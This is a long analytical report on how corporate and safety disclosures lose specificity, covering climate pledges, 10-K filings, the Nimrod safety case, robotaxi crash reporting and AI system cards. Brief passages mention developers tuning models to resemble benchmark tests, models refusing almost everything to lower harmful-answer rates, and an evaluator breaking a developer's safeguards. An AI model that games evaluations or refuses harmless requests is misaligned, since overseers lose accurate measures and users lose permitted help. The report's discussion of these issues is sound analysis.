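In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international panel, recommended what companies should tell investors about climate risk, under four headings. "Governance" and "risk management" cover committees and procedures. "Strategy" and "metrics and targets" cover how much a company stands to lose and what it will do about it. More than 2,000 companies and associations endorsed the recommendations, which were voluntary in most countries.

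Bingler et al. (2022), in *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, tested whether endorsing the recommendations changed what companies published. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to recognise text on each recommended topic, and ran it on six years of annual reports from more than 800 supporters. Between 2017 and 2020, the share of the reports on these topics rose by only about 1.9 percentage points, mostly in text about governance and risk management. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote little about strategy or targets, which investors need most. Bingler et al. suspected that supporters had mainly rearranged what they already disclosed. The amount of text is a crude measure, but the choice of topics is consistent with selective disclosure.

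In a larger study, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) measured how specific climate commitments were in 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020. They used ClimateBERT to find the commitments and classify each one as specific, meaning numerical and quantifiable, or not specific. Their "cheap talk index" is the share that was not specific. In a summary for investors, they reported that commitments increased by nearly 20 percent over the decade while the index rose by almost 80 percent. An 80 percent rise would, for example, take the number of vague commitments from 40 in every 100 to 72 in every 100.

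Companies could have raised the index by adding vague promises while keeping all their specific ones. But adding 20 vague promises for every 100 existing promises of any kind would raise the vague share by 80 percent only if that share started at 17 percent or less. If it started higher, the number of specific promises fell.

Turnover among the companies can't explain much of the change either, because the economists took the 1,543 companies in a global share index in January 2021 and traced them back in time. The result is close to a textbook case of drift, and none of the studies of AI or vehicle documents follows so many companies for so long.

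Vague climate commitments also look promotional. Slides on a working version of Bingler, Kraus and colleagues' *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions* report vaguer commitments at companies with more bad press about environmental incidents, as one would expect if companies use promises to repair their image. Between 2017 and 2020, total emissions also grew faster at companies with vaguer commitments. Over the whole decade there was no such link, so vagueness was at best a weak sign of poor performance.

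The study ends just before most companies made their boldest promises. *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (2026) found that, among nearly 2,000 large companies, the number that had pledged to reach net zero emissions rose from 34 in 2019 to 1,276 in 2024. A pledge to reach net zero by 2050 has a numerical target and a deadline, but it will be decades before anyone can show that the company broke it.

### Investors, auditors of targets and the law

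Bingler and colleagues also compared otherwise similar companies. The vague share was 3.9 percentage points higher at those that had endorsed the TCFD, and 3.6 points lower at those that Climate Action 100+, a group of large investors, had singled out for pressure. It did not differ significantly at companies that had announced a target checked by a third party, the Science Based Targets initiative.

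These differences are small compared with the rise over the decade, and they don't prove cause and effect, because companies chose whether to endorse the TCFD and investors chose which companies to press. The TCFD result also weakens and is no longer statistically significant at the usual level when the main analysis covers only 2017 to 2020, the years in which the recommendations existed. The investor result holds in both periods. Investors who ask for a figure and ask again the next year are probably harder to satisfy with a slogan than the general public is.

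The evidence on legal mandates is less certain. The UK announced in October 2021 that large companies would have to report in line with the TCFD recommendations from April 2022. *Disclosure Dynamism* (González Cortés, Lodh and colleagues, 2025) used ClimateBERT to analyse the annual reports of the 100 largest companies on the London stock exchange from 2016 to 2023. Both the number of climate claims and their share of each report increased. But the increase began well before the mandate, the study had no comparison group of companies not subject to the mandate, and the measure counts vague and precise claims equally.

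France offers somewhat better evidence. It has required large financial institutions to report climate risks in detail since 2016, and Bingler, Kraus and Leippold found that by 2020 French reports contained much more climate information, including more on strategy and targets. But French companies may have been more forthcoming to begin with. In their first study, the economists thought a mandate might end the cherry-picking. In the second they were less hopeful, and argued that even compulsory TCFD reports would not be accurate enough for investors without more standardisation and guidance.

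### Annual reports and defensive wording

Every company listed on a US stock exchange must file an annual report, usually on a form called the 10-K. An independent auditor checks the accounts, and investors can sue over false statements. If disclosures declined mainly because companies could publish what they liked, these reports should have stayed informative.

In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) analysed 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The number of words in sentences that appeared more than once in the same report rose from 800 to almost 3,300. Boilerplate, identified by stock phrases common to many companies, tripled, and so did text carried over from the previous year's report.

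The reports also became less specific over the same period. Dyer and colleagues counted references to particular people, places, organisations, times and numbers, and found an average of 52 per 1,000 words. After adjusting for company size, debt, losses and other characteristics, they found that the figure fell by about 0.74 a year, or from roughly 58 to 46 overall. The reports doubled in length, so a typical one probably still contained more specific details in 2013 than in 1996, perhaps 2,300 compared with 1,300.

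The trends were similar in a constant set of companies, so newcomers didn't cause them. Dyer and colleagues looked for the cause using a statistical method that sorts text into topics by the words that tend to occur together. They attribute virtually all of the growth to three of the 150 topics: fair value (how a company prices its assets), internal controls against accounting errors, and risk factors. Each topic was the subject of a new rule, and the text on it jumped in the year or two when the rule took effect. In 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, which didn't have to follow the rules on internal controls and risk factors, there was almost no text on either topic and no increase.

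The new text was also much less informative than the rest.

| Topic | Specific terms per 1,000 words | Informative numbers per 1,000 words | Boilerplate | Carried over from last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 14 | 1.3 | 29% | 86% |
| Internal controls | 26 | 4.3 | 87% | 90% |
| Fair value | 19 | 6.2 | 36% | 84% |
| Everything outside the compliance topics | 54 | 19 | 23% | 65% |

The risk factors in annual reports are the most relevant to safety documents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to list them since 2005 so that investors can learn what might go wrong at each company. But the risk factors companies wrote had barely a quarter as many specific terms as ordinary parts of the report, and most of the text carried over from year to year.

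This decay differs from that of the climate pledges. In *promotional decay*, praise and vague promises replace facts. In *defensive decay*, a company adds general warnings and standard wording that satisfy a rule or protect it from blame. Both make a document less specific. The invented robotaxi company's cars failed to stop for a dummy in 32 of 4,000 night-time runs, but the company would leave out this failure rate in either kind of report. In a promotional report, it would say that its cars protect pedestrians day and night. In a defensive one, it would say that they "may fail to detect pedestrians in certain conditions, which could harm our business".

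Defensive decay is easier to mistake for candor because the document is full of bad news. But a warning that cars "may fail" applies equally to a company whose cars fail once in a million runs and one whose cars failed last week. A researcher who counted boasts would miss this problem. A better test is whether a rival could copy the sentence into its own report unchanged.

Dyer and colleagues found that new rules explained the trend much better than companies' exposure to lawsuits, which explained little of it. Companies for which the rules were less relevant still wrote more, and their additions were especially repetitive and generic. A company with little to report on a required topic apparently finds it safer to write something standard than to say it has nothing to report.

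Dyer and colleagues measured features of the text, not its usefulness to investors, and Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, advised readers not to draw strong conclusions from any single trend. The repetition also makes small edits easier to spot. BloombergQuint's *10-K Company Filings Are Actually Worth Reading* reports that economists found that changes to the wording of a company's report predicted later movements in its share price, although the market barely reacted when the report came out. Investors had missed information that anyone could have found by comparing two years' reports. The same should hold for system cards and safety frameworks, where deleting a clause may matter more than adding a chapter.

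Regulators can also undo some of the damage. Text on internal controls peaked at about 3,900 words in 2006 and fell to about 2,100 around the time a new standard let auditors combine two reports.

### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

Engineers in dangerous industries use a stricter kind of document, the safety case, which Waymo and Google DeepMind have since borrowed. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The author starts with a broad claim, such as that an aircraft is acceptably safe to refuel in flight, and must break it into narrower ones, for instance that leaking fuel can't reach a pipe hot enough to ignite it. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, such as a test or an inspection. A critic can challenge any step in the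 argument. A VSSA, by contrast, may describe a lot of testing without stating what conclusion the tests support.

The UK has required safety cases at nuclear sites since 1965. It extended them to offshore oil after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, wanted operators to use the safety case to demonstrate to themselves that their work was safe, and to treat it as part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator.

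On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. The design flaws dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the accident, should have caught them.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who investigated for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

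The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases. It left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot duct. Haddon-Cave found that, at meetings in 2004 to hand over the work, BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The Ministry of Defence team that received the reports didn't read them carefully and later rated the duct hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence company acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

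BAE's silence about the open hazards was selective disclosure, but Haddon-Cave mainly blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Almost everyone involved shared that assumption, so the safety case became a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise to document a conclusion they had already reached. Nobody was writing for the public, and praise for the product played no part in the failure.

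The case also didn't start out as a good document and get worse. The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft only in September 2002, when this one was already under way. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, wrote that the wider regime had "lost its way" and produced "paper safety". The faults he listed include excessive length, obscure language, a lack of input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process. He wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger, and to have the ministry write them itself.

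The problem persisted after the Nimrod. In its manual, which draws on research from 2016, the Military Aviation Authority admitted that safety cases were too often "simply a repository for the Safety evidence", with nothing connecting the evidence to the claim. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case in its guide for inspectors, presumably because it thinks they could recur.

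The Nimrod disaster alone doesn't discredit safety cases. It is good evidence that a structured argument can fail when nobody reads it, but we can learn little from it about how often that happens. Wilkinson, reviewing a critical paper by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson for a US accident investigation agency, objected that it gave too much space to the Nimrod and argued that published North Sea data did not support her doubts about offshore safety cases. But supporters also have less evidence than they need. *Safety Cases* (2020) sets out basic questions that researchers still have to answer, including when safety cases meet the needs they are meant to serve and how to measure whether they do.

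### Restaurant grades

The best-known success story in disclosure policy is Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998 the county began giving restaurants a letter grade, based on its own inspections, to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Phillip Leslie credited the cards' simplicity and the fact that customers saw them before deciding whether to go in, according to UCLA.

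The health result is disputed. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found a 20 percent fall in hospitalizations. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader collected more than five times as much hospital data, covering 1983 to 2009, and concluded in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) that the finding did not hold up.

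Their main objection was that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began. Illness then dropped across the region. When Ho and colleagues ran the same analysis on neighboring counties, they found the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its grading. They also showed that a few outbreaks cause most hospitalizations, so in a study of only a few years it is easy to mistake the end of an outbreak for the effect of a policy.

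Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion in a reply, but reported that the fall in Los Angeles was clear only when compared with central and northern California, and not significant when compared with the rest of southern California. If the outbreak was regional, the southern comparison matters more, and it supports the critics. The grades may still have prevented illness, since Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the sounder methods could miss even a substantial effect.

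The higher inspection scores may also mean less than they seem to. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Ho of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found grade inflation in San Diego. Inspectors in New York scored restaurants inconsistently, according to the Transparency Policy Project's summary of the research. Inspectors can become generous even when a fixed format stops restaurants from choosing what to reveal. The evidence best supports the narrower finding that a simple grade, posted where people choose, can change what customers and restaurants do.

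### What carries over to vehicles and AI

The climate record is the closest match for AI companies' voluntary promises. Endorsing the TCFD required little of companies, and so did signing the Seoul commitments, which several companies had still not followed with a framework by the end of 2025. The finding on investors may also apply, though large business customers could take the investors' role for AI, and state permit officials could take it for vehicles. But AI developers have no agreed unit for the danger of a model, whereas every company can report its emissions in tonnes.

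Defensive decay is the more likely future for AI documents as laws begin to require them. The new state laws mostly list topics to cover, as the SEC's rule on risk factors did, and a developer with nothing precise to say about a topic can fill the space with a standard paragraph. Even voluntary documents show signs of this habit, such as the lawyerly edits in Waymo's 2020 VSSA. A comparison of AI frameworks over the next few years should therefore look for text that recurs across companies or from one version to the next.

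Robotaxis resemble restaurants in that they all do roughly the same job, minor failures are common enough to count, and a passenger could see a rating in the app before booking a ride. AI models, by contrast, do many jobs for people who want different things. Leslie similarly warned that a standard grade for health insurers would mean different things to different people, because customers differ over what matters, and that insurers might adapt to the criteria even if they were poor (reported by Stanford GSB, 2005). An AI developer can adapt to a test more directly than a restaurant can, by training its model on problems that resemble it.

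Both industries risk assuming that their products are "safe anyway", as people assumed of the Nimrod. Millions of uneventful miles are good evidence about ordinary collisions, but the Nimrod was in service for 30 years with a hidden fault that needed a rare combination of events to kill anyone. A new AI model has no such history, and its developer may release the next one within months. At that pace, the developer can't spend four years on a safety case and will have to reuse much of the argument it wrote for the previous model, including any assumptions that are no longer true.

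## Fixed formats and comparable measures

NHTSA gave companies twelve topics to cover in a voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA), and the SEC required them to include a heading for risk factors. Neither the topics nor the heading kept the documents specific, because companies can write whatever they like under them. A stricter format requires factual answers, such as the car's speed at impact. US vehicle developers have to give such answers after a crash, and some of them also publish VSSAs, so readers can compare how the same company writes in each format.

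### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

In June 2021 NHTSA issued the Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to crashes on public roads if the system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Switching off just before impact therefore doesn't exempt a crash from reporting.

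| Result of the crash | Self-driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A towed vehicle | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the company's vehicle hit something or crashed alone | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

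The definitions leave little room for judgment. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and causes two other cars to collide, it counts as involved in the crash even if nothing touched it. A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it hears of one from any source, including a news report, and it must file even if it hasn't yet verified the facts. It must answer every question or explain why it can't. A late, incomplete or false report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

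The form covers the vehicle, the road, what the vehicle hit, how it was moving, the damage, the worst injury, the airbags and whether the system was on. It also has space for a narrative. NHTSA publishes the answers monthly as a spreadsheet, without personal details or the exact day. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative.

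NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that 110 companies will submit about 9,574 reports and updates a year, each taking two hours. NHTSA's index lists only 35 developers that have ever published a VSSA, which the agency once expected to take 600 hours.

NHTSA has also changed the order several times. A 2023 amendment added a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes and revised the definition of an "engaged" system (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 amendment mostly reduced companies' reporting duties. Until then, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day, report every crash of a self-driving vehicle, however slight, and file a report each month even if nothing had happened.

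NHTSA argued that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, although the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Readers lose little from the longer deadline. The end of reporting for the most minor crashes matters more, because counts from before and after the change aren't comparable. Suppose other drivers hit a company's parked robotaxis ten times a month and cause about $500 of damage each time. The company would have reported ten crashes in May 2025 and none in July, though the same number happened in both months.

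In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the order and received 14, most of them supportive. Many also proposed changes, but the agency kept the order as it was.

### Waymo's entries and Tesla's redactions

Waymo's 2020 VSSA describes the company's procedure for handling crashes but doesn't mention any actual collisions. Waymo wrote that a car can detect a collision and notify the operations center, where trained specialists contact the police and talk to the passengers. Engineers can then analyse the data and change the software, and the company tests the repaired car before it returns to the road. The account is reassuring and may well be accurate.

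Waymo's crash reports from 2021 contain little besides the details of each crash. That October, an SUV hit one of its cars from behind in San Francisco while the car was braking behind stopped traffic. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-1731*, a copy republished from NHTSA's data, the speed was 1 mph, nobody reported an injury, the self-driving system was on and a test driver was in the car. The entry doesn't mention Waymo's mission or its billions of simulated miles.

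Two other entries are less flattering to Waymo's test drivers. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-1312*, a car had pulled over by itself, and the test driver then took control, moved back into the lane and hit a pickup. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-1728*, a test driver waiting to turn left tried to go around the car in front and hit a vehicle in the next lane. Waymo used the same flat phrase, "made contact with", in all three narratives, regardless of which vehicle hit the other. The VSSA had described the test drivers' training and fatigue checks at length but gave no example of a driver making a mistake.

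The crash reports also have gaps. The site lists the self-driving system as engaged in all three crashes, but only the narrative shows that a person was driving in two of them. The entries don't explain how the system works or whether Waymo changed anything afterwards. A VSSA would be the natural place for that information, but Waymo's gives no example of a crash that led to a software change.

The format doesn't fully explain the difference in tone, because crash reports are also compulsory, short and addressed to an agency that can fine the company. Still, the form leaves companies little room to promote themselves, and it draws reports from companies that would otherwise stay silent. Tesla has no VSSA in NHTSA's index, but it had to report its robotaxi crashes.

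Tesla used the exception for narratives to mark every one confidential, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes it as the only self-driving operator that had done so. Tesla argued that rivals could use the data to assess its progress, according to Digital Today. NHTSA tells companies to bracket the specific words they want to protect and to keep requests narrow, which is hard to reconcile with hiding every narrative in full.

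In May 2026 Tesla resubmitted the reports without the redactions. Most of the 17 crashes were not the system's fault. In one, an SUV hit a Tesla that was waiting at a red light, and in another a pedicab brushed a mirror. A company can therefore withhold ordinary facts out of habit or excessive caution. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that at least two of the cars had crashed while a remote operator was driving, which matters to anyone who wants to know how often the cars need human help.

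Tesla still redacts information about crashes. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reports that Tesla's cars had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on in two fatal crashes, and that Tesla redacted the reasons. The public can still learn from the fixed fields that the crashes happened and that people died, but the cause usually appears only in the narrative.

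### Crashes without mileage

Even a complete set of crash reports doesn't show how often a company's vehicles crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, states that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive. A company with 10 crashes in 1 million miles has twice the crash rate of one with 50 crashes in 10 million miles, even though it reports fewer crashes.

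*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), shows how much work a fair comparison takes. The researchers started with the reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of redundant records, and then crashes in which the system was off, the car was not on a public road or nothing had really happened, which left 736 crashes. They judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported only 22 percent of those to the police. Waymo had 89 of these more serious crashes, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and all the other companies together 10.

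The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its driverless mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 of the more serious crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. For crashes with injuries, the overall rate was 81 percent lower. Waymo reports 82 percent in its own comparison, which covers about 171 million miles through December 2025.

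The two results support each other, but both depend on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. If its safety record got worse, Waymo could stop publishing mileage, and outsiders would know the number of crashes but not the rate. This is already true of Cruise, whose 50 crashes could reflect bad driving or a lot of driving.

### California's disengagement reports

California did require companies to report mileage, but the figures were still misleading. Since 2014, companies with permits to test self-driving cars have had to report each year how far they drove and how often the safety driver took over "due to a technology failure or other concern", which the state calls a disengagement (California Department of Motor Vehicles announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026). Anyone can divide one number by the other and rank the companies, although the department warns that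 the reports are not meant for this.

Companies have some freedom to decide which takeovers count. In its first report, for the 14 months to November 2015, Google wrote that its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, but it counted 341 disengagements for the whole period and treated the rest as routine. That may have been a sensible reading of the rule, but a company that reported every takeover would have looked far worse with the same car.

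Routes can distort the rate just as badly, even when everyone counts in the same way. Take two invented cars that each drive 100,000 miles:

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet suburb | 18 takeovers in 90,000 miles | 1 takeover in 10,000 miles |
| City center | 20 takeovers in 10,000 miles | 90 takeovers in 90,000 miles |
| Total | 38 takeovers | 91 takeovers |

Car A has the lower rate, with 3.8 takeovers per 10,000 miles against 9.1 for Car B. But Car B needed half as many takeovers as Car A on both kinds of road, with 1 per 10,000 miles against 2 in the suburbs and 10 against 20 in the city. Its overall rate is higher only because its developer tested it mostly in the city, where driving is harder. A company that wanted a better ranking could move its tests to the suburbs. It could also tell its safety drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would lower the rate but make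 the tests more dangerous.

The reports also left out simulation, private roads, other states and any driving under a deployment permit. A company could therefore stop reporting disengagements for its commercial service, which most affects the public.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes the rules the state adopted in April 2026. Companies must report system failures, stuck vehicles, hard braking and miles traveled, and must give more detail about collisions. In February the DMV had proposed replacing disengagement reports with these measures and counting miles from commercial service as well as tests. Some provisions take effect in stages, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

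The proposed definition of hard braking is much more precise than "other concern". The car has to slow by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), at a rate of more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. Two companies with the same sensor log should get the same count, which was never true of disengagements. But the count depends on where the cars drive, so Car B could still look worse than Car A.

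### Formats for AI tests

AI developers have no equivalent of a crash form for system cards, but researchers have proposed several reporting standards. The most precise is STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies. It initially covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and comes with a three-page template. For each test, it asks developers to report:

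- the threat that the test relates to, and what score would be worrying
- the number and type of questions, with an example, and how the company graded the answers
- the version of the model that took the test, which safeguards were off, and how the testers tried to bring out its full ability
- the scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and how people did on the same test
- how the results affected the company's conclusion about the risk

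Most of these items would be easy to supply, because a company can hardly run a test without knowing how many questions it has. Yet OpenAI left the sample sizes out of its table of difficult prompts in the GPT-5.6 card. That table was outside STREAM's scope, but asking for sample sizes there too would have prevented the omission. Stating in advance what score would be worrying is harder but more valuable, because the company then can't decide after the test that a high result was acceptable.

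Recent cards already include some of this information, such as model versions and confidence intervals. This is weak evidence that STREAM has had an effect, because companies had their own reasons to include both.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each evaluation report cover six subjects: who the evaluators were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The report should also justify the choices, state the assumptions and admit the limitations. A developer could include all this in its system card instead of a separate document.

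Staufer and colleagues measured how far current practice fell short by scoring 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), but badly on access and resources (0.35) and on how the developer had selected and paid the evaluators (0.15). Readers could usually learn what the test was, but not whether the evaluators had enough time or depended on the developer for money.

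Scores also varied between documents from the same company. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 scored 1.44, the highest of all, while its card for the smaller Gemma 2 model, which the study lists under the same release month, scored 0.56. Google could clearly write a fuller report, and a fixed form might have made the two documents more similar. But the study covers reports published before audit cards were proposed or at about the same time, so it can't show whether they work.

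The 2026 disclosure recommendations from Partnership on AI, a non-profit, cover a different kind of document, namely the financial, sustainability and other public reports in which companies tell investors and others about AI. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) want companies to explain where their real risks are concentrated, how their strategy compares with competitors', and which managers and directors are responsible. They also want standard topics and formats, the same methods and categories each year, and a regular schedule. Neither is disinterested, since Wallace works for the organization and Allison-Hope advises it.

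A regular schedule would help a good deal, because a system card appears only when the company has a product to sell. The principle of materiality is more worrying. It would require companies to disclose whatever could reasonably influence the reader's decisions, but companies would first judge for themselves what qualifies. A developer could honestly conclude that a failed safety test doesn't matter to investors. The recommendations were still an open draft in September 2026, so it is too early to look for an effect.

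### One benchmark, several scores

Even without an agreed form, companies often report the same benchmark, but differences in how they run it and which questions they count often prevent a comparison. In July 2025, xAI's reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, about doubled within one model family depending on these choices and the version of the model. Grok 4 scored 25.4 percent without tools and 38.6 percent when it could search the web and run code. Grok 4 Heavy, a version that works on a problem several times in parallel, scored 44.4 percent with tools. It scored 50.7 percent on the questions that need no images.

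The exam has also changed. Its creators released about 3,000 questions in January 2025 and later cut them to 2,500. The questions and answers are online, so a model with web search could look them up. Anthropic used a blocklist to keep Fable 5 away from pages that might contain them. A rival with a shorter blocklist could get a higher score because its model found more of the answers.

A card that includes the settings lets a careful reader see that two scores aren't comparable, but it doesn't supply comparable ones. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words and found that two releases could each have long benchmark tables but share little evidence that allowed a clean comparison. Safety results are even harder to compare because companies often invent their own tests.

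### The requirements that do the work

These cases suggest that a document stays informative because of a few particular requirements, more than because it has a standard layout.

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | One company counts 341 takeovers where another would count thousands | The order's definition of a crash |
| A denominator | A large fleet looks more dangerous than a small one | Mileage under California's rules |
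| Comparison with the previous product | A new test hides a decline | OpenAI's reruns of older models |
| A "not tested" entry | Readers can't tell a bad result from a missing one | The duty to explain unanswered questions in crash reports |
| A dated archive | A company changes a claim and nobody notices | NHTSA's numbered versions of each crash report |

The most important requirements are shared definitions and denominators, because a number without them can be worse than no number. California's disengagement rates, for example, looked precise but could rank the better car last. These two requirements mainly help readers compare companies. To detect drift, readers also need an archive of past disclosures and a comparison with the previous product.

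Developers should compare the new model with the previous one on the same tests under the same conditions, as in the invented robotaxi company's night-time runs, and should report every result that got worse. They already have the previous model, so the comparison mainly takes computing time. The rule would be much weaker if the company could choose the tests, since it could rerun only those on which the new model did better.

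If every firm must write either a result or "not tested", a firm with a bad result can't leave the entry blank and look like a firm that never ran the test. It has to publish the result or lie, and lying is riskier than leaving something out. Some firms would then decline to run the test, but readers would know that they had. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card, and readers could have learned from a single line whether it had run safety tests on the model.

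NHTSA dropped a version of this requirement in 2025, when it stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with no crashes to report. Readers now have to assume that a company missing from a month's data had no reportable crashes. Previously, the company had to say so and could face a penalty if that was untrue. The monthly paperwork was tedious, but a yearly statement would have kept most of the benefit with one report a year instead of twelve.

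Staufer and colleagues built a similar idea into their scoring. A report that stated that nobody had reviewed the evaluation, and explained why, earned full marks for that subject. Unlike the usual list of topics, this rewards candor about a weakness.

An archive is inexpensive and helps keep disclosures comparable after they are revised. NHTSA gives an updated crash report the same number as the original and a new version number, and it keeps the data from before June 2025 on a separate page. Waymo also records changes to its own data. In its September 2025 log, it notes that two crashes were missing their dates and locations in an earlier download, and it alerts readers to the change in the federal rules. A researcher who finds a sudden drop in crashes can check whether it came from a change in driving or in how crashes were counted. For AI, *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues,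 2025) proposes giving each known safety hazard a standard identifier. Readers could then look up whether a later version fixed the hazard, even if the company had rewritten the whole card.

### Gaming and outdated measures

The usual objection to fixed measures is that companies will improve the number instead of the product. Under California's new braking measure, for example, a developer could program its cars to brake just below the threshold, even when a child runs into the road and the car should brake harder. It could also send its test cars down streets with a 30 mph limit, where hard braking doesn't count.

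A company could make its crash record look better by collecting less information, because it has to report only the crashes it learns about. NHTSA warns that firms whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than firms that wait for customers to complain. A manufacturer may never hear of a crash involving a Level 2 system, because private owners have most of these cars. NHTSA has also found companies that classified Level 2 systems as self-driving, and vice versa. These may be honest mistakes, but the label matters because Level 2 systems are exempt from reports on minor damage.

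A form is harder to game when improving one measure by gaming it would worsen another. Cars that brake too gently will have fewer hard-braking events but more collisions, and California collects both figures. Disengagement reports included no such second measure, so a company could delay its drivers' interventions and show only the improvement. An AI developer can lower a model's rate of harmful answers by making it refuse almost everything, so a model card should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

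Measures also go out of date. California kept disengagement reports for more than a decade, long after their flaws were well known. AI benchmarks go out of date much faster. Campsie and colleagues note that scores on several familiar benchmarks now cluster near the top, and that replacing them with harder ones interrupts the comparison between releases. A regulator that wrote today's benchmarks into a rule would probably be collecting useless figures within two years.

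A fixed format should keep the same reporting questions while letting the tests change. STREAM covers how many questions a test has and what score would be worrying, and both items will still apply when every current test is obsolete. On audit cards, evaluators state in advance what would make a result out of date, such as substantial further training. When a developer replaces a test, it can link the old and new series with modest extra work by running both versions once on the same two models.

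Developers will still need to describe unexpected problems in their own words. A form from 2023 is unlikely to have included a question about whether a model could control the style of its own reasoning, and OpenAI's disclosure about Astra was more useful than many of the standard scores beside it. The crash form has a narrative section for such problems, and Tesla's redactions show how much readers lose when a company can withhold it.

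## Outside checking and legal liability

A good disclosure form makes a company answer specific questions, but the answers can still be false. An outsider with access to the evidence might catch false answers, and a legal penalty might deter them. AI companies have let in more outside checkers since 2025, and California now penalizes some misleading statements about safety. But the companies still largely decide what the checkers see, and often what the public may read afterwards.

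### What a checker can see, publish and refuse

| Arrangement | What the checker usually sees | Who controls what the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| Test quoted in a system card | The model | The company |
| Review of a company's risk report | The full report and some extra evidence | The reviewer, subject to the company's cuts or veto |
| Audit of a vehicle safety case | The safety argument and the evidence for it | Mostly the company |
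| Staff-level access | Most internal tools and records | The evaluator, but the company can cut some kinds of information |

An outside tester whose results appear only in a system card has little say over how the company presents them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) broke OpenAI's safeguards in every round of its tests, and OpenAI reported this on page 77 of its system card. A tester can avoid this by publishing its own account, as UK AISI did after an incident during its tests of Claude Mythos 5.

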